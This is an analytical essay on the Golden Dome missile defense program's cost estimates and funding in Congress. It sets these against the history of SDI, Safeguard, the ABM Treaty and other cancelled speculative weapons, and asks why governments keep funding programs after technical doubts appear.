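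The price of an interceptor is very uncertain. Stein and colleagues found figures from past programs and proposals that ranged from $1.3 million to more than $110 million. They used the lowest figure to be generous, although the weapon the United States now uses to hit warheads in space costs about $60 million in today's money. Even so, most of their constellations would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the cheapest, at about $4 billion to deploy against Russia's new Sarmat missile, would let most of the warheads through because an interceptor could arrive after the missile had released all but the last of them.

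### Why do the official costs differ so much?

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in March 2026 that it would cost $185 billion over ten years. Two months later the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

The two figures are for different systems. Guetlein's is for the Pentagon's own design, which is largely secret. The budget office did not have that design, so it priced a system that could roughly meet the executive order's requirements. It described the result as "one illustrative approach," according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

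TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reported that the interceptors and their replacements account for more than 60 percent of the larger figure of $1.2 trillion. That is over $700 billion, or about $23 million per interceptor if each lasts five years. Removing them would still leave more than $450 billion, so the Pentagon must also be planning fewer of the other weapons, leaving out years of operation or expecting lower prices. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mostly on the interceptors.

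Even at $1.2 trillion, Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could attack only ten missiles at once. The Congressional Budget Office wrote that the system would not be "an impenetrable shield" and could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at CSIS, pointed out that the estimate depended on assumptions about the number and type of interceptors. He also gave the budget office credit for admitting that it did not know the program's real cost (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

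Guetlein has often complained that outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon was also withholding it. David Mosher, who directs the budget office's national security analysis, said in August that the Pentagon had refused requests for briefings. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the first briefing was five days before a Senate hearing on September 29. The SDI office had been more open with the physicists who reviewed its beam weapons.

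### Is a limited defense more realistic?

Many supporters want a defense against small attacks and do not expect one that could stop everything Russia has. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that North Korea's growing arsenal will push the United States to deploy more interceptors. Its examples of small attacks also include an accidental launch, an unauthorized attack by a single submarine, and a small strike meant to frighten the United States into backing down. A defense might make such a strike less tempting, and it could save many lives even if some warheads got through. The American Physical Society study estimates that one warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

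Supporters also think that interceptors in orbit should be reconsidered. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues that they may now be viable, partly because of commercial industry. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed 2,000 small interceptors, each weighing between 40 and 80 kilograms, for about $25 billion. David Wright, a physicist who studies missile defense, replied that this was far too light. Wright estimated that the part that hits the missile would weigh 95 kilograms with its fuel, not counting the rocket that carries it there.

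Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, argue that even limited defense is too difficult. They led the American Physical Society's 2025 study, so their article is not independent confirmation of it. They point out that the attacks supporters themselves use as examples are large. A Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and a coercive strike might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles at once. All of these attacks could include decoys. Lamb and Grego expect the ground-based system in Alaska and California to be unreliable for the next 15 years against more than a few missiles, even missiles with only simple countermeasures.

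This argument is strongest for larger attacks and weakest for a single accidental launch, which nobody would have timed to exploit a gap. The American Physical Society study estimates that 400 interceptors could defend against one Hwasong-15 at an initial cost of $8 billion to $13 billion, which is affordable by Pentagon standards. But the same constellation might not reach one Hwasong-18, and its orbits would not cover Russia's launch sites, which are too far north.

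A limited system could also increase the threat it was meant to stop. Interceptors placed to stop North Korean missiles would also pass close enough to hit China's, and China could respond by building more missiles or attacking the satellites. The study notes that a defense against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects an arms race immediately. It leaves open whether a partial defense would still be worth having as a deterrent or a bargaining tool.

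### The aims narrow

On September 17, 2026, Guetlein said that Golden Dome would prioritize defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack," according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against these two threats. The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies, including directed energy.

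Golden Dome set its narrower priorities in less than 20 months, while SDI took about four years to move from Reagan's speech to a plan for stopping part of a Soviet attack. Protecting leaders is easier than protecting a country because interceptors can be based close to a few important sites. At the September hearing, Senator Angus King of Maine asked "who is protected and who isn't?"

Technical criticism may have contributed to the change, but Guetlein presented it as a decision about the order of the work and did not say that the Pentagon had given up the wider goal. The plan for 2035 still looks optimistic about lasers. The American Physical Society study reports wide agreement that lasers able to destroy ICBMs in the boost phase will not be feasible within 15 years. However, the second stage may include only lasers against drones or cruise missiles, which are a more modest goal.

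The Pentagon is also developing space-based interceptors through a contest with four milestones and about $3.2 billion in prizes. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone, which involved ground tests of parts such as spacecraft engines and data links. For the second, starting in 2027, they must launch interceptors to a chosen point in space. Each contractor that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to do so will get another $40 million.

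Paying for results could prevent some of SDI's waste, because a company that fails a test doesn't collect the prize. It could also show what a working interceptor weighs and costs, the main uncertainty in the estimates. But reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile, and even a perfect interceptor would not change the absentee ratio. A series of tests could therefore succeed and the system still be too expensive to deploy.

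### Did Congress object to the technology?

The July 2025 reconciliation law provided $24.4 billion for missile defense, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. Six months later, the Pentagon had still not given appropriators a full account of how it would spend about $23 billion of that money, according to Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know how* (2026). Appropriators had asked for a final design, a schedule and measures of performance, and without these they had little basis for a technical judgment.

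The administration requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027. Only $398 million of this was in the regular budget, and the other $17.1 billion depended on a second reconciliation law. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that such a law was unlikely. The House draft of the regular spending bill included only the $398 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Reconciliation money goes through other committees, so the omission of the rest was not a judgment on the technology.

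In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed adding $9.4 billion in regular funding to the $398 million, for a total of about $9.8 billion. That is 44 percent less than the request, a larger gap than SDI's average of 31 percent. But the committee said it supported the program and objected to its reliance on one-time money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

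The committee treated many other programs the same way. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, says the bill moved nearly $69 billion of requested one-time money into regular funding, including some for fighter jets. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. It also notes that stopgap bills do not extend programs funded by reconciliation.

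The committee came closest to a technical objection when it discussed cost. It noted that the budget office's $1.2 trillion estimate was far from the program's figures, and asked for an independent estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Among individual senators, King went further and thought nationwide coverage was "not in the cards," while Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, asked the budget office for better-informed analysis. The project also faced pressures unrelated to its design. In August, Jeff Crank, chair of the House's Golden Dome Caucus, said that paying for the war in Iran threatened the project, as Novelly reported in *Golden Dome Caucus chair says building support* (2026).

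Congress's stated reasons were therefore mostly procedural, and the money for 2027 is still undecided. On November 16 the program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said her office was "not concerned" about working under a stopgap bill because it had already committed all its existing funds. A week later the White House asked Congress to put $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next stopgap. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports the White House's warning that, without the money, the program could not continue production begun under the 2025 law. The current stopgap expires on December 11.

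It is too early to apply the two-budget-year test in full. The American Physical Society published its study in February 2025, and Congress approved the $24.4 billion five months later, so funding grew in the first year. If the Senate's figure becomes law, funding measured by yearly totals will fall by more than half in the second year. That would look like a response to the physicists and the budget office, although the committee's aim was to give Golden Dome steadier funding.

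## What has ended speculative weapons programs and races?

Governments sometimes stop funding speculative weapons, as when President Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered bomber program in 1961 and the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. Programs can end because of technical evidence, a better substitute, a new government, budget pressure or an agreement with the rival, and usually several of these apply at once. When Kennedy cancelled the bomber, he had been in office for less than ten weeks, reviewers had doubted the plane for years, and long-range missiles could already do its job.

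The timing of a cancellation helps to separate its causes. If officials knew about a technical problem for years before they stopped a program, the problem may have been necessary for the decision, but something else must explain why they acted when they did.

### What it would cost to defend American cities

The best-documented case is the attempt to defend the United States against Soviet missiles in the 1960s. In late 1959 the Army asked to build 120 batteries of Nike Zeus, its nuclear-armed interceptor, at a cost of $13 billion to $14 billion. President Eisenhower refused because his technical and military advisers wanted careful testing first, and he declined to spend $137 million that Congress had provided for early production. Seven years later, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara wrote with relief that better radars and missiles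 had appeared so quickly that the Army would have had to remove most of the Zeus system almost before it was working.

The most important objection in the long run was cost. In April 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DDR&E (1961), called the prospect of protecting cities against a mass attack "bleak". It was confident that Zeus could destroy missiles arriving a few at a time. But the Soviets could add decoys, extra warheads or warheads that were hard to detect on radar, and each addition would cost them less than the interceptors needed to counter it.

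In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent (2008) describes a 1964 Pentagon study he led as an Air Force general. It compared five ways to save American lives in a nuclear war: shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, hunting submarines and striking Soviet missiles on the ground. His team shifted money among the five until an extra dollar saved about the same number of people in each. The team calculated that the United States would have to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defense, for 70 percent of Americans to survive the attack it assumed.

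The team then assumed that the Soviets would respond by building more missiles, and calculated how much the United States would have to spend to keep the same share of its people alive. The published study put the figure at 80 cents for each dollar the Soviets spent, assuming 70 percent survival, which favored the defender. That calculation used the official exchange rate for the ruble, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When the team assumed that Soviet missiles cost about as much as American ones, the figure rose to about $2 for 70 percent survival and perhaps $6 for 90 percent. Kent gives the revised figures only roughly, in a memoir published more than 40 years later.

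McNamara's 1966 memorandum contains a similar calculation, which depends on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack. The table shows how many dollars the United States would have to spend to offset one Soviet dollar. It gives the 1964 study's survival rates of 90 and 70 percent as approximate deaths.

| American deaths | 1964 study, as published | 1964 study, as revised | 1966 memorandum |
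|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 million | $1.70 | probably $6 | $4 |
| 33 million | – | – | $2 |
| 44 million | – | – | $1 |
| 55–60 million | $0.80 | about $2 | $0.80 |
| 66 million | – | – | $0.60 |

The finding that offense could cheaply outbuild defense was therefore strongest if the United States wanted to keep deaths low. At around 60 million deaths, estimates differ on which side would have the advantage. This made little difference politically, because no government could present 60 million deaths as a success. When McNamara saw Kent's results, he observed that critics would point to that number. He concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should instead negotiate a treaty to limit nationwide defenses.

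The case against a large defense also depended on the Soviets responding to it. McNamara estimated that a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans if the United States had no missile defense. A defense costing $9.9 billion would cut that to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing, but only to 90 million if they added 200 mobile missiles. He considered a response virtually certain, since the Soviets would want to be able to retaliate just as the Americans did. His own department was already acting this way, having spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on ways to get through a Soviet defense and planning to put three warheads on each new Minuteman.

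Some experts disagreed with him. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, favored deployment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also wanted to start building. The task force worried that a Soviet defense would leave American leaders unsure whether they could retaliate, while Soviet leaders remained certain they could destroy undefended American cities. It argued that a partial American defense would make both sides unsure. This argument did not require the defense to work well, so the cost calculations did not really address it.

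### A tied Senate and a treaty

In 1967 McNamara failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both countries should limit their defenses. China tested its first hydrogen bomb that June. According to Spinardi, President Johnson feared that an opponent in the 1968 election would accuse him of allowing an "ABM [anti-ballistic missile] gap", and he pushed McNamara to compromise. The result was Sentinel, the small defense against China. McNamara later blamed political pressure for that decision, but he had already suggested in his 1966 memorandum that a limited system might be worth its cost of about $4 billion, since it might stop a small Chinese attack, an accidental launch or an attempt at nuclear blackmail.

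Ten of Sentinel's 15 planned areas were major cities, which drew in people who had never followed the dispute. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets" because the Soviet Union would target them. Congress had pressed for a missile defense for years, but the Vietnam War had made many members more skeptical of the military's claims. Seventeen days after President Nixon took office, his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel. The administration then turned it into Safeguard, a system to defend missile silos.

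On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on a proposal to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to save it. The system was easy to criticize because its new purpose was to defend missile silos, but its design had not changed. Spinardi quotes a later judgment that the design was "too large, soft and expensive" for that purpose, where "soft" means easily damaged by a nuclear explosion.

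In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two missile defense sites. An amendment two years later reduced this to one. Spinardi interprets the treaty as both governments admitting that offensive missiles would always have the advantage, so building more defenses would only give them another way to compete.

American officials had known about the cost problem for 11 years by then, but Soviet agreement was new. A government may accept that a defense is a poor investment and still be afraid to go without one while its rival builds one. The treaty removed that fear, which another technical study could not have done, and it lasted 30 years.

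The treaty did much less to slow the competition in offensive weapons. The United States had developed multiple warheads partly to overwhelm a Soviet missile defense, and it continued to deploy them after the treaty kept that defense small. The Soviets also deployed multiple warheads, which became one of the main arguments against Safeguard.

### Why Safeguard closed

The Pentagon was planning to cut back the Safeguard missile defense before construction was finished. According to Lang (2017), in an Army command's *SMDC History*, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Army in the summer of 1973 to plan for reduced operations in fiscal 1977. Until then, the North Dakota site would give the Army experience in running the system.

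The Safeguard site had two large radars and 100 nuclear-armed interceptors. According to Lang, it became fully operational on September 28, 1975, three days ahead of schedule. That same day, the House Appropriations Committee recommended closing it. Both chambers had voted to close it by November, and President Ford signed the bill on February 9, 1976. The next afternoon, the Army switched off the equipment that ran the missile defense. The site had been partly operational since April 1975 and ran for about four and a half months after becoming fully operational. *The End of Safeguard* (2024), from the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site, calls the popular story that it worked for only one day a myth.

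Safeguard was closed even though, as Lang reports, the Army rated its performance reliable and within the design specifications. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* attributes the closure mainly to the system's running cost, the Soviets' multiple warheads and the treaty, which did not allow a second site to strengthen the first. There were also doubts about how Safeguard would perform in battle; for example, its own nuclear explosions might have blinded its radars. Bell Labs had warned about the system's effectiveness in April 1970, almost six years before the closure. In that time the treaty had reduced a possible national network to a single site, which was much easier for Congress to give up.

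Supporters complained that Congress was scrapping a defense it had already paid for to save some operating money. About 1,500 people in the nearby town of Langdon, roughly a third of its population, worked at the Safeguard site, and the town lost 45 percent of its people after the closure. The town's dependence on the site didn't save Safeguard, perhaps because so few members of Congress represented people who would be hurt by the closure. Congress kept the long-range radar, which could still warn of an attack, and the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) records that the Army modified it for that purpose.

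### The German and American atomic bombs

Germany gave up on a large atomic bomb project in 1942, much faster than the United States gave up on its Safeguard missile defense system. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the leadership expected that to be too late to affect the war. The army handed over control of the research, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, did not make it a major industrial project. Scientists continued on a small scale, mainly trying to build a reactor.

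The physicists had found only that a bomb would come too late, not that it was impossible, and their forecast was reasonable. The American project, with far more money and no bombing raids to disrupt it, tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The German decision was probably easier because the country was already short of raw materials and labor, so every factory built for a bomb would have meant fewer tanks or aircraft that year.

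The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

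The documents were about Germany and gave American officials no reason to doubt that their own bomb would work, so continuing the project did not mean ignoring technical evidence. The most expensive factories were already built, and officials had another use for the bomb in the war against Japan. Even the scientists who objected did not ask the government to stop the project. In July 1945, 70 of them signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. The project produced a working weapon and, like the Minuteman build-up, continued after the fear that had justified it proved mistaken.

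### Five shorter cases

The Airborne Laser was a chemical laser in the nose of a Boeing 747, meant to destroy missiles in their boost phase. It cost about $5 billion over 16 years. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the second aircraft and reduced the first to a research project. He argued that the laser's range was so short that the plane would have to circle inside enemy airspace. The plane shot down a test missile in February 2010, but the Pentagon still ended the program in 2012. Although the test showed that an airborne laser could destroy a missile, Gates had objected to its short range.

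The National Aero-Space Plane was supposed to take off from a runway and fly into orbit on engines that took oxygen from the air. President Reagan announced it in 1986. In 1988 a Defense Science Board task force warned that much of the technology was not ready. The government ended the project in 1993 and 1994, as military budgets fell, after spending well over $1 billion without building the plane.

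No single finding clearly ended the Navy's railgun program. The prototypes, which fired projectiles with electric current instead of gunpowder, worked, but their barrels wore out quickly and their range was short compared with that of new missiles. The Navy stopped requesting money for the program in 2021, after about 15 years and $500 million. By then it had found that ordinary guns could fire a version of the railgun's projectile, and it wanted the money for other weapons, including hypersonic missiles.

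The hafnium "isomer bomb" came closest to a simple test of a physical claim. Some hafnium nuclei store energy for decades, and in 1999 a team in Texas reported that it had released some of this energy early with a dental X-ray machine. If so, a small amount of hafnium might make a powerful explosive. In 2001 physicists at Argonne National Laboratory tried the experiment with a far more intense X-ray source and saw no effect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded more work anyway. The program was tiny by military standards, but it continued until Congress cut off the money in 2004, about three years after the negative result.

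From the 1970s the CIA and the military also spent about $20 million on research into remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. A National Research Council panel working for the Army reported in the late 1980s that 130 years of research had produced no scientific case for psychic powers. The program continued until 1995, when the CIA commissioned a review and ended the program within months. One of the two main reviewers thought the laboratory results showed a real effect, and the other did not. But the review found that remote viewing had never provided information that guided an intelligence operation, so the CIA could end the program without settling the scientific dispute.

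### What records of cancelled programs show

These cases are better known than most cancellations. McNicol (2017), in *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations*, examined 312 major American weapons programs that entered full development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. The government cancelled 58 of them, or 19 percent, including Safeguard.

The cancellations clustered in years when the budget for buying weapons was shrinking. After inflation, that budget fell about 65 percent between fiscal 1985 and 1994, and about 45 percent between 2008 and 2013. The government cancelled 32 programs in the 14 budget years of decline, about 2.3 a year, and 26 in the other 38 years, about 0.7 a year. McNicol calculated that a cluster as large as the first would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000.

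Rising costs were a weaker predictor of cancellation. McNicol could estimate cost growth for only 25 of the cancelled programs, and 10 of those (40 percent) had costs per unit at least 50 percent above the original estimate. So did 43 of the 156 completed programs with usable figures (28 percent). The true difference is probably larger, because a cancelled program's last report may leave out cost increases that had not yet appeared.

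This is good evidence that budget pressure affects when governments cancel weapons, but weaker evidence about which weapons they choose. An official who has to cut something may pick the program with the worst test results, in which case technical evidence would strongly affect the choice but not the timing. McNicol also notes that some programs cancelled around 1990, such as a small mobile ICBM, had lost much of their purpose when the Cold War ended. Most of the 312 programs were also more mature than the weapons discussed here, since they had already received approval for full development.

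The individuals in charge seem to matter too. Official reports clearly attributed seven cancellations to a defense secretary, at least four of them to Gates. Congress initiated only about 17 percent of all cancellations and the armed services 36 percent, though a service may cancel a program because it expects someone else to do so and wants a say in where the money goes.

The U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), known as the Decker–Wagner report, found that the Army ended 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010, 15 of them after 2000. Since 1996, the Army had spent more than $1 billion a year on programs it eventually cancelled. From 2004, the figure was $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion a year, more than a third of the Army's spending on developing and testing new equipment. Much of this went to Future Combat Systems, a large plan for networked vehicles, but even without it, cancelled programs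 would have accounted for about a quarter of that spending.

The panel interviewed more than 100 people and found that most programs ended for several reasons. Programs often began with immature technology, unlimited requirements and optimistic budgets, and costs then rose until support disappeared. Only a few ended because the threat had changed. *Failure is not an Option* (Bogan, Kellermann and Percy, 2017), a smaller study of eight cancelled programs, including the Airborne Laser, also stressed slow technical progress and changing requirements.

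The panel distrusted the Army's official explanations, which usually mentioned "affordability" or a "change in priorities" and sometimes contradicted what panel members knew from having worked on the programs. The Army agreed to adopt 63 of the panel's recommendations (Lopez, 2011, *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations*). A weapon that needs much more money because its technology doesn't work becomes unaffordable, so an official record can list a technical failure as a budget decision. This problem affects any attempt to sort endings by cause, including the one below.

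### How long the endings took

The table lists the most important cause first. The delay is the time from the first clear negative finding described here to the end of the program.

| Case | Main causes of the ending | Finding | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | technical evidence (too slow), scarce resources | 1942 | 1942 | months |
| Manhattan Project | did not end | November 1944 (no German bomb) | – | – |
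| Plans for a nationwide missile defense | agreement with the rival, technical evidence | April 1961 | May 1972 | 11 years |
| Safeguard | technical evidence, treaty limits, operating cost | April 1970 | February 1976 | almost 6 years |
| Remote viewing | technical evidence | late 1980s | 1995 | about 7 years |
| National Aero-Space Plane | budget pressure, technical evidence | 1988 | 1993–94 | 5–6 years |
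| Hafnium bomb | technical evidence | 2001 | 2004 | about 3 years |
| Airborne Laser | technical evidence, new government | 2009 | 2012 | about 3 years |
| Navy railgun | better substitutes, budget pressure | no single finding | 2021 | – |

Nine cases, almost all chosen because they ended, can't show how often evidence stops a weapon. The delays also depend on which finding counts as decisive. For remote viewing, the delay falls from about seven years to a few months if that finding is the 1995 review.

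The cases disprove the strong claim that governments always ignore technical evidence, but most of the programs ended slowly, as Safeguard did. Of the seven delays in the table, only the German one was shorter than two years, so the other six programs would have counted as "continued" under the two-budget-year test. A program that survives two years of bad news, as Golden Dome may, could still be early in a similar delay.

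## Why do governments keep paying, and can it be rational?

Most of the programs that ended for technical reasons kept their funding for years after the first serious signs of trouble. Some of that continued funding may have been sensible, because a weapon that will probably fail can still be worth paying for if success would be valuable enough. The other common explanations don't depend on the weapon working. A government may want something to trade away in negotiations, sponsors may be able to hide weak results, contractors may want the money, and officials may be unwilling to write off what they have already spent.

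### When is a long shot worth paying for?

By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI, which two of its former directors called an "investment" in an article included in Reagan and colleagues. Suppose a program costs $30 billion and has a 1 percent chance of producing a benefit worth $2 trillion, where the chance and the benefit are invented numbers. The average benefit is $20 billion, so a government that commits all the money at once loses $10 billion on average.

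Now suppose a $3 billion test can show whether the weapon works, and the government spends the other $27 billion only if the weapon passes.

| Plan | If the weapon works (1%) | If it doesn't (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit $30 billion at once | gain $1,970 billion | lose $30 billion | lose $10 billion |
| Test first, stop after a failure | gain $1,970 billion | lose $3 billion | gain about $17 billion |
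| Test first, continue after a failure | gain $1,970 billion | lose $30 billion | lose $10 billion |

The $17 billion is option value, the worth of keeping a possibility open until more is known. It depends on the government's willingness to stop. If about 63 percent of bad weapons went ahead, because the test missed their faults or officials ignored the result, the gain would disappear. Rejecting working weapons does less harm in this example. If the test wrongly rejected half of them, the average gain would still be about $7 billion.

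The calculation is less useful for choosing which long shots to fund, because a large enough assumed benefit can justify almost anything. With a $2 trillion benefit, committing the full $30 billion at once breaks even at a 1.5 percent chance of success, and testing first breaks even at about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 660. For missile defense, the assumed benefit can be much larger. One warhead over a large city could kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, which is roughly the value US agencies use. Someone who assumes a benefit of $200 trillion could justify spending the full $30 billion without any test on a 1 in 6,000 chance of success.

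Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 600 from one of 1 in 6,000 for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so whether the program looks worth funding depends on the benefit assumed. The same reasoning would support every other long shot with an equally large benefit, and a government can't fund them all. Small chances of harm also count, and a 1 percent chance that the program sets off an arms race costing $2 trillion would cancel the entire benefit.

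### Did officials treat missile defense as an option?

Some officials have funded research without committing to deployment. In 1963 McNamara declined to deploy Nike Zeus and instead funded Nike X, initially a set of studies and exploratory projects. Nike X used electronically steered radars that could follow many more targets, and it added a faster interceptor that could be launched after the air had stripped away light decoys. This approach let McNamara keep open the possibility of a defense without buying a system that would soon have been obsolete.

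President Clinton's plan for a national missile defense came closer to the worked example. In 1995 a Republican Congress passed a bill requiring a working system by 2003, and Clinton vetoed it. The next year his administration offered a compromise called "three-plus-three," which Spinardi describes. The Pentagon would demonstrate a system in about three years and could then deploy it within another three if the country needed it. In 1998 a review panel led by retired general Larry Welch warned that the schedule risked a "rush to failure." The second and third attempts to hit a target missed, and Clinton left the deployment decision to the next president.

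Up to that point the tests had worked as they should in an option, because failures delayed the larger expense. But the plan provided for a decision about deploying the system and none about ending it. It also protected Clinton from the charge of being soft on defense. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that deployment would begin, although the test results were still mixed. The tests seem to have affected when the government deployed the system more than whether it did.

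Supporters of SDI sometimes used the language of options too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Bill, with Its Priorities Wrong, Deserves a Veto* asked for at least $3.5 billion for SDI in fiscal 1991 as "an insurance policy against the Saddam Husseins." In July 1990, two Democratic senators proposed cutting funds for nearly ready interceptors while protecting long-term work such as lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal* objected that this would make SDI "a pointless research program" that could not keep its political support. Someone who only wanted to keep a possibility open should have been fairly content with research, but Heritage wanted deployment. It was right, though, that an option is worth little if nobody will ever use it.

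Missile defense also has no test as decisive as the one in the example. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of testing, told Congress in 2000 that it was "impractical" to run fully realistic flight tests across the range of possible attacks. Cheaper tests can still rule out a bad design, so they have some option value, but even a series of successes would leave much uncertainty about whether the system would work in a real attack.

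### Skeptics who were wrong

People who want to keep paying often cite experts who were confident and wrong. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate nuclear rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. The Soviets tested an ICBM less than 12 years later. President Truman wrote in his memoirs that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him in 1945 that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

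In a milder example from missile defense, the Army asked an official named John Walsh in the 1970s to authorize the Homing Overlay Experiment. Safeguard's interceptors had needed nuclear warheads that could destroy a target about a mile away, but the Army now claimed it could hit an incoming warhead directly. Walsh was skeptical but eventually approved the tests, and the fourth interceptor hit its target.

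These errors are a reason not to take an expert's 1 percent at face value. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the experts are right, and a 10 percent chance that they have badly misjudged the technology and the true figure is 20 percent. The combined chance of success is then:

(0.90 × 1%) + (0.10 × 20%) = 2.9 percent

With a $2 trillion benefit, a modest doubt about the experts is enough to reverse the decision, because committing all $30 billion at once would gain $28 billion on average instead of losing $10 billion.

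But promoters also make mistakes, as Teller did with the X-ray laser. If the promised benefit is ten times too high, the same program loses about $24 billion on average, even with the better odds. An official who discounts the skeptics but accepts the promoters' figures corrects only for the skeptics' errors.

Famous mistakes are also poor evidence of how often skeptics are wrong, because people quote the striking errors more than the reviewers who correctly doubted the nuclear-powered bomber. How much weight a doubt deserves depends on the reason for it. Leahy's experience was with conventional explosives, which work differently from an atomic bomb. Bush was judging what engineers knew how to do in 1945, and they later learned to do more. The objection that most space-based interceptors will be out of range rests on geometry, which engineers can't change.

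### Weapons to trade away

A government may pay for a weapon it doubts will work because a rival would make concessions to stop it. The weapon can serve this purpose without working, as long as it worries the rival. Safeguard is probably the best example. The Nixon administration argued that it needed the program as a bargaining chip in arms talks, and in 1972 the Soviets agreed to limit missile defenses, which they had declined to do in 1967. Safeguard may have helped change their minds, though much else had changed in those five years.

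A bargaining chip is useful only if its owner is willing to trade it, and a program that begins as one can attract supporters who will block any trade. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination Star wars the strategic defense initiative* reports that hard-liners feared SDI would "be cashed as a bargaining chip" if Congress did not agree to deploy it. They wanted the defense itself. Reagan had already refused to confine SDI to the laboratory in return for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and he refused to back off during a long fight with Congress in 1987.

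Outsiders also find this explanation hard to check. Officials can call any failing program a bargaining chip, and they can't admit to a bluff without destroying its value.

SDI was also useful in domestic politics, whether or not it worked. It helped Reagan answer the Nuclear Freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons. In December 1984 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wrote to him that "you have thrown the left into an absolute tizzy." Critics of SDI now seemed to be arguing for leaving Americans undefended. Cirincione thinks that Democrats kept funding the program largely to avoid looking weak. On this account Reagan gained most of the political benefit soon after his speech, and the failure of a laser years later would not undo it.

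Adams (1997), in *Congressional Attitudes Toward Missile Defense*, argues that policy shifts when prominent people use powerful images to spread beliefs that nobody can test. Opponents of Sentinel in the 1960s used the image of a mushroom cloud over American backyards, and supporters of missile defense in 1991 used pictures of Patriot missiles. The Patriot case fits the theory well. Congress became more favorable to missile defense because of reported successes that most analysts later rejected. But the theory is hard to test, because a historian can find a powerful image before almost any change in policy.

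### Secrecy and the design of tests

Sponsors decide how to test a weapon and often who sees the results, so they can protect a weak program from criticism without lying. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied missile guidance, pointed out that a test is evidence of how a weapon would perform in war only if people accept that the test is similar enough to war. A sponsor can always dismiss as unimportant whatever differences critics find.

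In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie also argued that the people most certain about a technology are often those who are committed to it but don't produce the data. People who run the tests know what can go wrong, and outsiders may distrust the whole institution. SDI's managers fit this pattern. They were more optimistic than most of its scientists and favored technologies that made impressive demonstrations. According to Spinardi, even James Fletcher, whose report had an optimistic public summary, said there was no such thing as a nuclear umbrella.

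Supporters also tried to influence how people heard about the evidence. A plan in a file at the Reagan Library (2024) proposed monitoring press accounts of SDI and having supporters "actively counter" the organizations opposed to it. The effort may have had little effect. The same file contains a newspaper article in which Senator Barry Goldwater, a Republican, blamed a lack of trust for the program's declining support in Congress.

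Even public evidence can have little effect. In *Arguments That Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton compares the physicists and computer experts who advised on missile defense. Physicists could support their objections with accepted equations and numbers, but computer experts had no comparable way to show that a very large program would be unreliable, so their warnings took longer to gain influence. This may be one reason Parnas's argument about untestable software did less damage to SDI than the physicists' figures for laser power.

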